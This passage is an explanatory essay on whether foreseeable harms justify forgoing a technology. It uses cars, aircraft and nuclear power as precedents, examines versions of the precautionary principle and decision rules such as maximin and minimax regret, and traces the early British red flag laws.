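# Do foreseeable risks justify giving up a transformative technology? The precedents of cars, aircraft and nuclear power

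## What is the argument from cars, aircraft and nuclear power?

Cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations are standard examples in a long-running debate about whether a society should refuse to use a new technology when it can see serious dangers in it. The car dates from the 1880s, powered flight from 1903 and nuclear electricity from the 1950s. All three have killed people, and cars and aircraft are now part of ordinary life almost everywhere. Opponents of stopping some newer technology argue that a more cautious generation would have stopped these three as well, and that everyone since would have been worse off.

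The argument has been around for a while. BikeBiz, a cycling trade magazine, reported a version from a conference that the British magazine Spiked organised, where scientists imagined a past run on precaution and found it had no aeroplanes, railways or cars, and no vaccines or ploughs either. Cars, aviation and nuclear fission appear together in Capitalism Magazine's *The Coward's Epistemology* (2026), an opinion piece whose author readily concedes that none of them was safe, in any precautionary sense, when people began to use it. Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

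1. Cars, aircraft and nuclear power had serious harms that people could foresee.
2. A rule of forgoing every technology with serious foreseeable harms (deciding never to develop or use it) would have forbidden all three.
3. Forbidding them would have been a mistake.
4. So the rule is wrong.
5. So societies do better to deal with harms as they appear.

Steps 1 to 4 argue against the rule by counterexample. If the three premises are true, the rule fails. One technology would be enough to show this, so someone who doubts that nuclear power was worth having can drop it and rely on the car. Step 5 doesn't follow from the rule's failure, because there are other policies besides refusing an invention and waiting for it to hurt someone. Step 5 needs two more premises, which usually go unstated. The first is that correcting harms as they appeared served people well in these cases, and better than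 more caution at the start would have done. The second is that the next technology resembles cars, aircraft and reactors in whatever made correction possible.

The rule in premise 2 is also extreme because it counts harms and ignores benefits. Harsimony (2026), in *Prioritize real benefits over speculative harms*, argues that such a rule would forbid a great deal, including the Wright brothers' test flights, because almost any technology does some harm during development, while its benefits are still speculative. That seems right, but few people defend the rule in that form, and the example counts only against strong versions of the precautionary principle (a family of rules about acting before the science is settled). Cass Sunstein, writing in the magazine Regulation (2002), placed versions of the principle on a continuum, from weak ones that nobody reasonable would reject to strong ones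 that would upend regulation.

### Calabresi's gift

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a federal judge, used a thought experiment to make law students less sure that forbidding the car would have been a mistake. That claim, premise 3, looks like the safest in the argument. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints the thought experiment from Calabresi's 1985 book *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law*. An evil deity appears to the president, or to whoever controls the legal system, and offers a gift that will make life more pleasant. The gift can be anything, however idealistic or greedy, except that it cannot save lives (a restriction Calabresi later drops). In exchange, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random every year to die horribly. Nearly all the students refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the automobile, which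 by his figure killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

The students have just refused a gift that would kill one fifty-fifth as many people as the car, which they accept. They can now take the gift, say that their great-grandparents should have refused the car, or find a difference between the two. The story doesn't show which response is right. People who retell it in defence of technology treat the refusal as the error, but a critic of the car could use the same story to argue that accepting the car was the error.

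Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in a passage quoted in Keating's *Pricelessness and Life* (2005), treats it as a myth that societies want to avoid accidents whatever they must give up. People sacrifice lives for convenience as well as for great moral principles. Engineers built the Mont Blanc tunnel to shorten the journey from Rome to Paris, though they knew that about one man would die for every kilometre, and travellers take planes and cars when slower, safer means exist. Calabresi thought some accidents "worth having", but he also thought that a society could not give up its belief that life is beyond price. He regarded this conflict as tragic and thought no formula could resolve it. In a later remark that the Cato Institute quotes, he observed that people do not want to price lives and do not want the government to tell them "too obviously" that some are not worth saving.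 His view supports the claim that nobody refuses every trade of lives for benefits, but it leaves open which trades are good and so falls well short of an argument for letting technologies go ahead unchecked.

Keating accepts that safety has to be weighed against other goods, but objects to how little some of those goods are worth compared with the lives put at risk. On this view, it is fair to put lives in significant danger only for something comparably valuable, so a more pleasant life cannot justify a thousand deaths, however many people enjoy it. Cars might still be justified, because ambulances and food deliveries use the same roads as Sunday drives. The deity's gift could hardly be, because it is stipulated to save nobody. The students could have pointed to this as one real difference between the gift and the car.

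*Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a version the writer heard as a student, in which cars kill 50,000 people a year and the class had to assume that they save no lives. The writer protested at the time that cars do save lives, and years later found a second objection. The story makes the listener a central planner who condemns 50,000 people, but the same toll spread over 300 million people is a yearly risk of about one in 6,000 for each person. Careful drivers can reduce that risk, and many people might accept it in return for a car. The objection is fair for people who get that benefit, but it doesn't cover those who bear the risk without it. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, counts 39,254 Americans killed by cars in 2024, of whom 7,080 were on foot.

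Wittasek, a fire-protection engineer, retells Calabresi's story as a mock prospectus for the car that lists the deaths and leaves the benefits blank. Anyone would turn it down. Nobody sold cars that way, and the first American car advertisement, in 1898, read "Dispense With a Horse". The deity in Calabresi's story states the exact number of deaths in advance, but no one deciding about cars in 1898 had that number.

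### "We didn't ban cars"

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave a clear modern version of the argument in a blog post about artificial intelligence, which Henshall (2023) covered on 11 July 2023 in *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI*. In the passage that GeekWire quotes, Gates recalls that the first car crash came soon after the first cars. "But we didn't ban cars", he continues; people adopted speed limits, safety standards, licensing and drunk-driving laws. In the extract that the Boston Global Forum published, he ends by saying that the best reason to expect people to manage the risks of AI is that "we have done it before".

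Gates's argument differs from the refutation in steps 1 to 4. He reasons from past successes to the next case, which is the inference behind step 5, and his argument does not depend on anyone believing that we should forgo whatever is dangerous. His inference needs more support than the refutation does, because a single example such as the car can refute a universal rule but is weak evidence that people will manage whatever comes next.

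Gates's nuclear example also differs from the one in the premises. *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he credits the nonproliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war, which concerns weapons and is little evidence about power stations. In the same post, Gates rejects a temporary halt to new AI developments because criminals would not stop. That may be a good reason, but it does not depend on the history of the car, because not banning a technology is compatible with having paused it for a while.

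### Four responses to a dangerous technology

Much of the confusion comes from treating every form of caution as a ban. There are at least four things a society can do:

- Forgo the technology, which means deciding not to develop or use it at all. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* is a fair statement of this position.
- Delay it, until a set date or until people know more. The 2023 open letter that Pringle describes, which called for a six-month pause on AI systems more advanced than GPT-4, was a proposal of this kind.
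- Allow it under conditions that regulators set before the harm occurs, such as licences, design standards or a duty to monitor.
- Allow and correct, also known as trial and error: let people use the technology, watch for harm and fix what goes wrong.

The argument in steps 1 to 4 counts against forgoing a technology, but not against the other three options. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) similarly complains that critics treat precaution as if it meant bans, when it can as readily mean stricter standards, monitoring or liability. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the charge that precaution paralyses decisions is fairest when high-level officials use it to make yes-or-no decisions.

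In practice, conditions on a technology can be so heavy that they amount to forgoing it. Early motoring law in Britain allowed cars but required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of them. AEI, an American think tank, presents the early speed restrictions as a classic case of precaution, while adding that precaution need not mean prohibition. But a car that may go no faster than a pedestrian loses most of its usefulness. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a similar account of American nuclear power, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its requirements until new plants became uneconomical.

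People disagree about whether pausing AI would mean giving it up. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting, because people don't forget about something so valuable. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, expects the reverse, because progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to revive once investors were scared off. A case against giving up AI is also a case against pausing it if wolajacy is right, but the two need separate arguments if Grace is.

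The drawback of allowing a technology and correcting it later is that correction takes time. Gates lists the rules for cars accurately, but they came slowly. Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) reports that the United States required seat belts in new cars only from 1968, and airbags in all new passenger cars only from 1998, some four decades after engineers had shown that airbags could work. Car makers called each requirement premature. So the car is a precedent both for correction and for a long delay in which people died from a problem with a known remedy.

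### What people can know beforehand

Premise 1 is ambiguous between harms that were foreseen and harms that were foreseeable. A harm was foreseen if somebody described it before it happened, and foreseeable if the knowledge and methods of the day would have allowed someone to do so, whether or not anyone did. The deaths in the Mont Blanc tunnel were foreseen, down to a rate per kilometre. With the car, the kind of harm was easier to foresee than its size. Anyone in 1900 could work out that a heavy machine moving at speed would kill some of the people it hit. To predict 55,000 deaths a year, a forecaster would have needed to know how many Americans would own cars, how far they would drive, and how fast.

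The meaning of "foreseeable" matters because premises 1 and 2 have to use the word in the same sense. A rule can only forbid what its users know about, or could find out, when they decide. If people in 1900 expected the car to do only modest harm, a rule against serious foreseeable harm might have allowed it. The car would then be an example of a harm that the rule missed, not a counterexample to the rule.

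Stirling follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, who distinguished risk from uncertainty about a century ago. Later writers added ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can put reliable probabilities on them, as an insurer can for next year's road deaths. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but lack reliable probabilities. An engineer in 1955, for example, could describe a reactor accident but had almost no operating record to estimate how often one would occur. Under ignorance, people cannot list the possible outcomes. Stirling's examples are the thinning of the ozone layer and BSE (mad cow disease), whose mechanisms came as a surprise, so no calculation could have included them.

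Expected value, the usual tool for weighing harms against benefits, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 90 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10 per cent chance of killing 5,000 people has an expected value of 900 − 500 = 400 lives saved. The method needs probabilities, so Stirling objects to using it outside conditions of risk; its defenders reply that a considered guess is better than no number. It also reveals a second ambiguity, in premise 3, because a gamble can be a good one and turn out badly, or the reverse. Even if the car turned out well, that does not show that allowing it was the right decision given what people knew in 1900.

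Irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo with any acceptable effort, such as the extinction of a species. Every road death is irreversible, but a country can still reduce the number of deaths next year. The policy of allowing a technology and correcting its harms depends on being able to reduce later harm in this way. Harsimony, who would let technologies proceed until concrete harm appears, calls this policy a heuristic and grants that some risks may be too great for it.

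### Where the precedents differ

Almost every country adopted cars and aircraft, but several, including Austria, Italy and Germany, rejected nuclear power or gave it up. Either side can therefore cite nuclear power, as a dangerous technology that societies rightly allowed or as one that they wrongly held back. Countries with nuclear power can also be compared with countries without it, whereas we can only imagine a country without cars. AI Impacts judges that the American slowdown in building reactors probably reduced economic growth somewhat but was hardly catastrophic. If so, premise 3 is weaker for nuclear power than for the car.

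Each step of the argument calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Questions that test it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The harms were serious and foreseeable | What harms did people foresee from early cars and aircraft? How accurate were the early forecasts of nuclear accidents? |
| 2. The rule would have forbidden all three | What does the precautionary principle require? |
| 3. Forbidding them would have been a mistake | Were cars and aircraft worth the harm they did? What happened where nuclear power and supersonic flight were given up? |
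| Unspoken premise: correction served people well | What is the case for dealing with risks as they arise? How well did societies learn from accidents? When does learning from harm come too late? |
| Unspoken premise: the next technology is similar | Can the record of past technologies guide decisions about new ones? How is the argument used about artificial intelligence? |

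## What does the precautionary principle require?

Writers who think that precaution would have stopped the car seldom specify which version of the precautionary principle they mean, though the versions differ greatly. Three texts come up repeatedly. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at a conference that June, deals with precaution. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the Wingspread statement, the work of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others who met for three days that January. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is a much longer set of guidelines for officials.

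| | Rio, 1992 | Wingspread, 1998 | European Commission, 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers it | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | A possible danger that scientists have evaluated but cannot pin down with enough certainty |
| What it demands | Not using uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, which it does not specify | A decision whether to act and, if so, proportionate measures that officials keep under review |
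| Who bears the burden of proof | It does not address this | Whoever proposes the activity | The maker, for products such as drugs and pesticides that need prior approval; otherwise case by case |

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, reprinted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay action. They may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or the threat is minor, and the principle would not have required anyone to ban the car.

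Unlike Rio, Wingspread does not require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent, whereas the rival "proactionary principle" puts it on those who want restrictions. How much this demands depends on what the proponent has to prove. The Science and Environmental Health Network explains that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", which no car maker could honestly have done in 1900. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a misconception that proponents must prove safety with certainty, and interprets the requirement as meeting some threshold. A threshold such as "no more dangerous than a horse and carriage" would have been a real test, but some cars might have passed it. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whom the encyclopedia cites, points out that a company that has to show its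 product is safe has a reason to study it, while one that can sell it until somebody proves harm may prefer not to.

Much of the European Commission's text restricts how officials may use the principle. They have to compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, treat similar risks alike, and revise their measures as evidence comes in. They must not aim at zero risk, and they may decide to do nothing. The Commission grants that a total ban can be "the sole possible response to a potential risk", but says officials should first consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. For the car, that would have meant considering speed limits and licences before a ban.

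### Which versions could forbid a technology?

Richard Stewart, an American law professor, sorted versions of the principle by what regulators have to do. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, paraphrases his four types:

- Non-preclusion: uncertainty about a substantial harm does not stop regulators from acting.
- Margin of safety: regulators hold an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
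- Best available technology: operators must use the safest equipment there is, unless they show that the activity carries no appreciable risk.
- Prohibition: regulators ban the activity, unless its supporters show that it carries no appreciable risk.

Only the prohibitory version requires giving up a technology, though a strict margin of safety could come close, as Britain's red-flag rule did for early cars. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes closer to the prohibitory version than any other international document. Under the Charter, activities should not proceed when "potential adverse effects are not fully understood". Nobody fully understood the effects of cars in 1900 or of reactors in 1955, so applying it literally would have stopped both.

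The second premise of the argument, that the rule would have forbidden cars, aircraft and nuclear power, is therefore true of the 1982 Charter and of Stewart's prohibitory type. It is false of Rio and very probably false of the Commission's guidelines, and for Wingspread it depends on the standard of proof. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precautionary principles should not be ranked by strength, because precautionary practices are too diverse to compare on one scale. That may be right in general, but whether a version can end in a ban is a narrower question, which one can usually answer by reading what the version requires regulators to do.

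### Three rules and one table

Philosophers and economists have tried to replace these phrases with exact decision rules. Suppose a society must either adopt or forgo a technology that will prove benign or harmful, and that it can put a value on each outcome. Adopting the technology yields 100 if it is benign and −80 if it is harmful. Forgoing it yields 0 either way.

| | Benign | Harmful | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
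| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt | 100 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who follows maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of adopting is −80 and the worst outcome of forgoing is 0, so this person forgoes the technology.

Someone who follows minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in the same circumstances. Adopting the technology if it is harmful gives a regret of 0 − (−80) = 80, and forgoing it if it is benign gives a regret of 100, so this person adopts it.

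Calculating expected value requires a probability of harm, *p*. The expected value of adopting is 100(1 − *p*) − 80*p*, or 100 − 180*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

So the same table can support either answer, and the rules also differ in how sensitive they are to the numbers. If the benefit rises from 100 to a million, maximin still means forgoing the technology, because the rule doesn't count benefits that might be lost. Minimax regret does count them, and in this table it favours adoption whenever the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Expected value gives the same recommendation when *p* is one half, so a person who chose minimax regret because they had no probabilities would in this case act as if harm and safety were equally likely.

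Each rule has supporters who regard it as the real meaning of precaution. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke favoured minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defended maximin, with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through. A lake is dying and nobody is sure why. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. The worst result of treating the lake is −17, if it dies anyway, and the worst result of leaving it alone is −12, so maximin favours leaving it alone. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for neglecting a lake that the chemical would have saved. Hansson thought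 that leaving the lake alone was the precautionary choice. Maximin in his example is a reason not to intervene, so it isn't simply a rule in favour of regulation.

A table with two rows also leaves out most of a society's options. A third row could represent allowing the technology under conditions, worth, say, 70 if it is benign and −20 if it is harmful. The largest regret for this option is 30, so it is now the best option under minimax regret. Its expected value is 70 − 90*p*, which is higher than that of unconditional adoption when *p* is above 1/3 and higher than that of forgoing the technology when *p* is below 7/9. Someone following maximin would still forgo the technology, and would do so under any conditions that left some chance of a net loss.

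### Gardiner's conditions, applied to the car and the reactor

Maximin can be absurdly cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, it favours the first, giving up a possible 8 to avoid losing 1. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, accepted this in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) and defended the rule only for special cases. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used similar ones in his theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, they are:

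1. The decision-makers cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Someone deciding about the car in 1900 could foresee fatal collisions but not their number, so the first condition holds at least in part. The second is doubtful. People who saw the car as a rich man's toy would have met it, but people who wanted to travel faster and further cared a good deal about the gains. The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet with the same forecast. A few hundred deaths a year was a realistic forecast, but people who already lived with railway and horse accidents would hardly have found it unacceptable. A forecast of 55,000 American deaths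 a year might well have counted as unacceptable, given that Calabresi's students refused a gift that would kill 1,000, but few people would have called it realistic when hardly any Americans owned a car. Gardiner's rule would probably have allowed the car, in which case the car is not a counterexample to it.

The reactor in 1955 comes closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions. An accident was then a matter of uncertainty rather than risk, which meets the first condition. The threat was also realistic, and many people would have called the loss of a town or a farming region unacceptable. The remaining condition, the second, makes sense only if the guaranteed minimum is itself tolerable. A country with plenty of cleaner power could have given up reactors and cared little about the lost benefits, but one that would have burned more coal instead was not guaranteed a tolerable minimum, because coal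 smoke also kills. So applying Gardiner's rule to the reactor requires knowing what would have replaced it.

Steel raises a different objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He reads Gardiner's conditions more strictly, as requiring that the precaution cost very little and be sure to prevent the catastrophe. Nearly every rule of choice recommends the precaution in such a case, but that agreement doesn't help when precautions are expensive or unreliable, as they usually are. This is a strong criticism of the four conditions as a general guide, though they can still serve as a test of when maximin is safe to use. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) suggests another foundation for precaution. People may follow maximin because they give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, rather than because they dislike unknown probabilities. This weighting can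 vary in degree, so a society could pay extra attention to the worst case without ignoring everything else. Economists separately defend precaution by appealing to option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

### Sunstein's objection that the principle forbids everything

The best-known objection to strong precaution is that precautions carry risks too. Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (*Regulation*, 2002) takes the principle to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment that meets a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Nuclear power stations carry some possibility of catastrophe, so the principle seems to require a ban. But a country that bans them is likely to rely on fossil fuels such as coal, which pollute the air and contribute to global warming. Because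 the ban also carries a possible risk, the principle forbids it, along with doing nothing and every option in between.

Substitutes such as coal are only one source of the problem. Precautions can also deprive people of benefits, as when long testing delays a medicine that would have saved lives. They also cost money, and making people poorer may cause deaths, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that range from one death for every $7 million of regulatory spending to one for every $50 million. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually, though on the worst assumptions the old limit was causing more than a hundred deaths a year. At one death per $7 million, spending $200 million could cause nearly 30 deaths. Sunstein does not vouch for any of these estimates,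 but he argues that a principle that requires acting on speculative evidence must apply to this evidence too.

He thinks people overlook the problem because they consider only some of the risks, which makes the principle's advice seem clear. They feel losses from a new technology more keenly than benefits they never receive, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind.

If Sunstein is right that the precautionary principle forbids every option, the argument from the car needs revising. The principle would have forbidden cars, but it would also have forbidden going without them, since horses hurt people and patients die when ambulances are slow. It would therefore not have produced any decision. Precaution would have kept everyone on horseback only if people had applied the principle to cars and forgotten to apply it to what they already used. Sunstein thinks people do behave like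 this. The story of the car may then be a fair warning about this habit, but the habit is different from the rule in the second premise.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle few people hold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most versions require a severe danger, so a trivial side effect of a regulation would not trigger them. Randall also denies that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But both sides of the nuclear debate can point to severe dangers, so limiting the principle to such dangers does not resolve the conflict.

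Sunstein does not object to weak versions of the principle like Rio's, which he calls a truism. But he also reports a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no one should take costly steps against global warming "until we are sure" it is a problem. Rio's version contradicts that view, so it is not a truism to everyone.

### Steel's requirement of consistency

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, treats Sunstein's two criticisms as a dilemma: weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and strong ones are incoherent. He doesn't think it is enough to reply that precautions need not be bans, because milder measures can also cause harm serious enough to trigger the principle. A fixed threshold of evidence fails for the same reason whenever the evidence of harm from the precaution also meets it.

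Steel keeps the weak version as a constraint on every decision, so uncertainty is never a reason for inaction against a serious threat. He then allows many specific versions of the principle, each combining a level of harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. Which version people may use depends on proportionality, which he defines through two tests. Consistency requires that the version that justifies a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires people to prefer less costly precautions among those that pass the first test.

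The tests give a fairly clear answer in Sunstein's example. The version "if there is some scientific evidence that a power source could kill thousands of people, ban it" supports a ban on reactors. But if the country would burn coal instead, and there is evidence that coal smoke could kill thousands, the same version also counts against the ban, which therefore fails the consistency test. Enclosing each reactor in a strong building and siting it far from cities would pass, because those measures do not themselves threaten thousands of lives. If any of several such measures would be enough, efficiency favours the cheapest. A ban could still pass the consistency test in a country with a safe and plentiful substitute. Steel's principle can thus forbid a technology, but only after a comparison with whatever would replace it.

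Steel's procedure answers the charge of incoherence but leaves a large decision to somebody's judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people first choose a safety target and count any failure to meet it as harm. They then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. Philosophy does not supply the target, so two people who agreed on all of Steel's rules in 1900 could still have disagreed about the car if one would have tolerated 1,000 deaths a year and the other would not.

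### Peterson's impossibility theorem

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, argued in 2006 that any serious version of the principle conflicts with ordinary standards of rational choice. Unlike Sunstein, he does not argue that the principle contradicts itself. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four conditions of Peterson's more general theorem. In these conditions, a "fatal" outcome is any outcome bad enough to call for precaution, wherever one draws that line.

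- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
- The Archimedean condition: if a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better non-fatal outcome, some non-negligible cut in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible circumstance, do not prefer the other.
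- Total order: preferences rank all the acts, and the ranking never runs in a circle.

Each of these looks reasonable, but no one can satisfy all four. Boyer-Kassem illustrates the Archimedean condition with numbers adapted from Steel, and the same numbers can show where the four conflict. Suppose two plans have four possible outcomes, of which only −10 is fatal.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 (fatal) |
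| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plan B | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

1. Going from A to B moves 10 percentage points from +10 to +5, which costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.
2. It also moves 10 points from −10 to −5, which gains 0.5.
3. The two changes cancel. If this is the exact balance that the Archimedean condition promises, A and B are equally good.
4. But B has a 15 per cent chance of a fatal outcome and A has a 25 per cent chance. If that difference is sufficient, the precaution condition requires people to prefer B.
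5. In a consistent ranking, B cannot be both better than A and exactly as good.

Peterson's theorem uses comparisons such as "more likely", so it does not depend on numerical probabilities. It also assumes dominance, which this small case doesn't need.

Boyer-Kassem rejects the theorem's Archimedean condition without disputing its logic. Peterson introduced the condition for this theorem, and it is not a standard part of decision theory. People who believe in precaution think that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for the risk of them, whereas the condition assumes that enough benefit always can. The two therefore conflict, and a believer in precaution has no reason to accept both.

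He also thinks Peterson's precaution condition misstates the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, the managers of a leaking nuclear plant choose between two repairs. With illustrative numbers, suppose the first repair kills the team in one scenario, which has a probability of 20 per cent. The second kills them in any of six different scenarios, each with a probability of 7 per cent, so its total risk is 42 per cent. Peterson's condition compares 20 with 7 and favours the second repair, which no cautious person would choose. Finally, the theorem requires a list of all possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most under ignorance, when nobody can draw up such a list.

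The repairs example seems to refute Peterson's wording. The reply about rates of exchange works for real catastrophes, and Nassim Taleb and his colleagues likewise reserve their strictest rule for risks of ruin. The reply is less convincing when the threshold for a "fatal" outcome is low. In the example of the leaking plant, Boyer-Kassem counts the death of a repair team of perhaps ten people as fatal. If nothing could make up for a risk of ten deaths, it was wrong to dig the Mont Blanc tunnel and is wrong to run an airline, yet people accept such exchanges all the time. The reply therefore justifies a precautionary rule for disasters far larger than any car crash, but not one that would have ruled out cars.

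Later work has narrowed the dispute. Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves similar results without assuming that people can compare all outcomes or all likelihoods. One of his theorems needs only two conditions, which conflict. Suppose two farming plans each have a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The first has a 60 per cent chance of a good harvest and a 30 per cent chance of a poor one, and the second has these figures reversed. Under the ordinary condition that a plan is better when bad outcomes are less likely, people must choose the first. Under the precautionary condition, plans with equal chances of disaster are both acceptable, so people may choose the second. Stewart admits that a defender of precaution might reject this treatment of ties. Most defenders surely should, because they can put avoiding disaster first and still use the size of the harvest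 to choose between equally dangerous plans.

### Jonas and the weight of bad forecasts

The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", under which people should give more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later writers have turned this into a precautionary principle for beliefs, so that evidence of serious harm counts for more than equally good evidence of safety. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who keep discounting evidence on one side will end up with a distorted picture of the world. In the long run this could hold back science and do more harm than good.

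One reply is that regulators and scientists have different aims. A scientist who reports a nonexistent effect adds an error to scientific knowledge, while a regulator who misses a real effect may leave people in danger. Despite his theorem, Peterson defends a precautionary principle of this kind for officials. He thinks they should care more about whether their beliefs are likely to protect health than about whether those beliefs are likely to be true.

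That gives up more than it needs to, as the earlier table shows. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of harm at 40 per cent. The expected value of adopting is then 60 − 32 = 28, so the society adopts the technology. An official who follows Jonas and gives the pessimistic forecast double weight changes the odds of harm from 40:60 to 80:60. This raises the probability to about 57 per cent, just over the limit of 5/9, so the society forgoes the technology. A second official leaves the probability at 40 per cent but counts the harm double, as −160. The expected value is then 60 − 64 = −4, and the society again forgoes the technology. Both officials reach the same decision, but only the first now believes something that the evidence does not support, and may carry that belief into the next decision.

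Toxicologists already work in the second official's way. They often take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. They build in this margin because they don't know how sensitive people are, and they need not believe that people are a hundred times more sensitive than rats. Harris and Holm's objection therefore counts against distorting the forecast but not against acting cautiously on an honest one. People can also compare honest forecasts with what happened and find out whether the forecasters tended to expect too much harm or too little.

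## What harms did people foresee from early cars and aircraft?

A popular story about foolish warnings concerns Germany's first railway. In the story, a board of royal physicians in Bavaria asked the state around 1835 to prohibit steam travel. The physicians warned that rapid movement would give passengers "delirium furiosum", and that just seeing a train pass could cause it. If people insisted on travelling anyway, the physicians wanted the state to at least put a six-foot fence on both sides of the track.

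The physicians probably never wrote anything of the kind. Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, traces the story to the Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke, who used it to mock southern Germans. Later historians cited Treitschke and then each other, often to show that early fears of technology come to nothing, and Hitler retold the story in *Mein Kampf* to ridicule experts. One historian doubted it as early as 1920. Several people later searched the Bavarian archives without finding the document, and the transport archive in Nuremberg concluded that it had never existed. Joerges did not search the archives himself, and his essay partly makes fun of historians and professional forecasters, but the citations he traces are real. The closest anyone has found to a source is a barber and "second class healer" who apparently ranted that the railway's steam and speed would make people ill.

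Anyone who compares old forecasts with what happened must first check that the forecasts were really made. This is fairly easy for the car, because the British Parliament debated road vehicles for decades and kept a record.

### A red flag for steam engines

Parliament passed the Locomotive Act of 1865, which people remember as a red flag law against cars, before there were cars. It was meant for traction engines, heavy steam machines that hauled loads along ordinary roads. *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (Gordon, 2024) recounts that the Act limited them to 2 miles an hour in towns and 4 in the country. Each engine needed a crew of at least three, and someone had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

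Legislators worried most about frightened horses. In 1861, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record of debates, one peer predicted that road locomotives would frighten horses and that people might die as a result. The bill the Lords debated in 1865 therefore forbade drivers to sound a whistle or blow off steam on the road, and required them to stop whenever anyone with a horse signalled. The Earl of Caithness thought the danger manageable. He had driven a steam engine 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groat's without frightening a single horse, though he admitted frightening many people. In the Commons, an opponent of the bill also worried that the roads were too narrow and too weak for such machines.

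The Earl of Hardwicke, who moved the bill in the Lords, presented it as a relief for the owners of engines. An Act of 1861 had set higher speed limits, 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns, but it also let a government minister ban engines wherever local authorities thought them dangerous. So many authorities had asked for bans that the engines had almost stopped running. Hardwicke wanted fixed conditions instead, so the precaution that was later widely ridiculed was at the time a compromise in favour of engines. The Earl of Carnarvon objected that the bill removed the best safeguard in the existing law.

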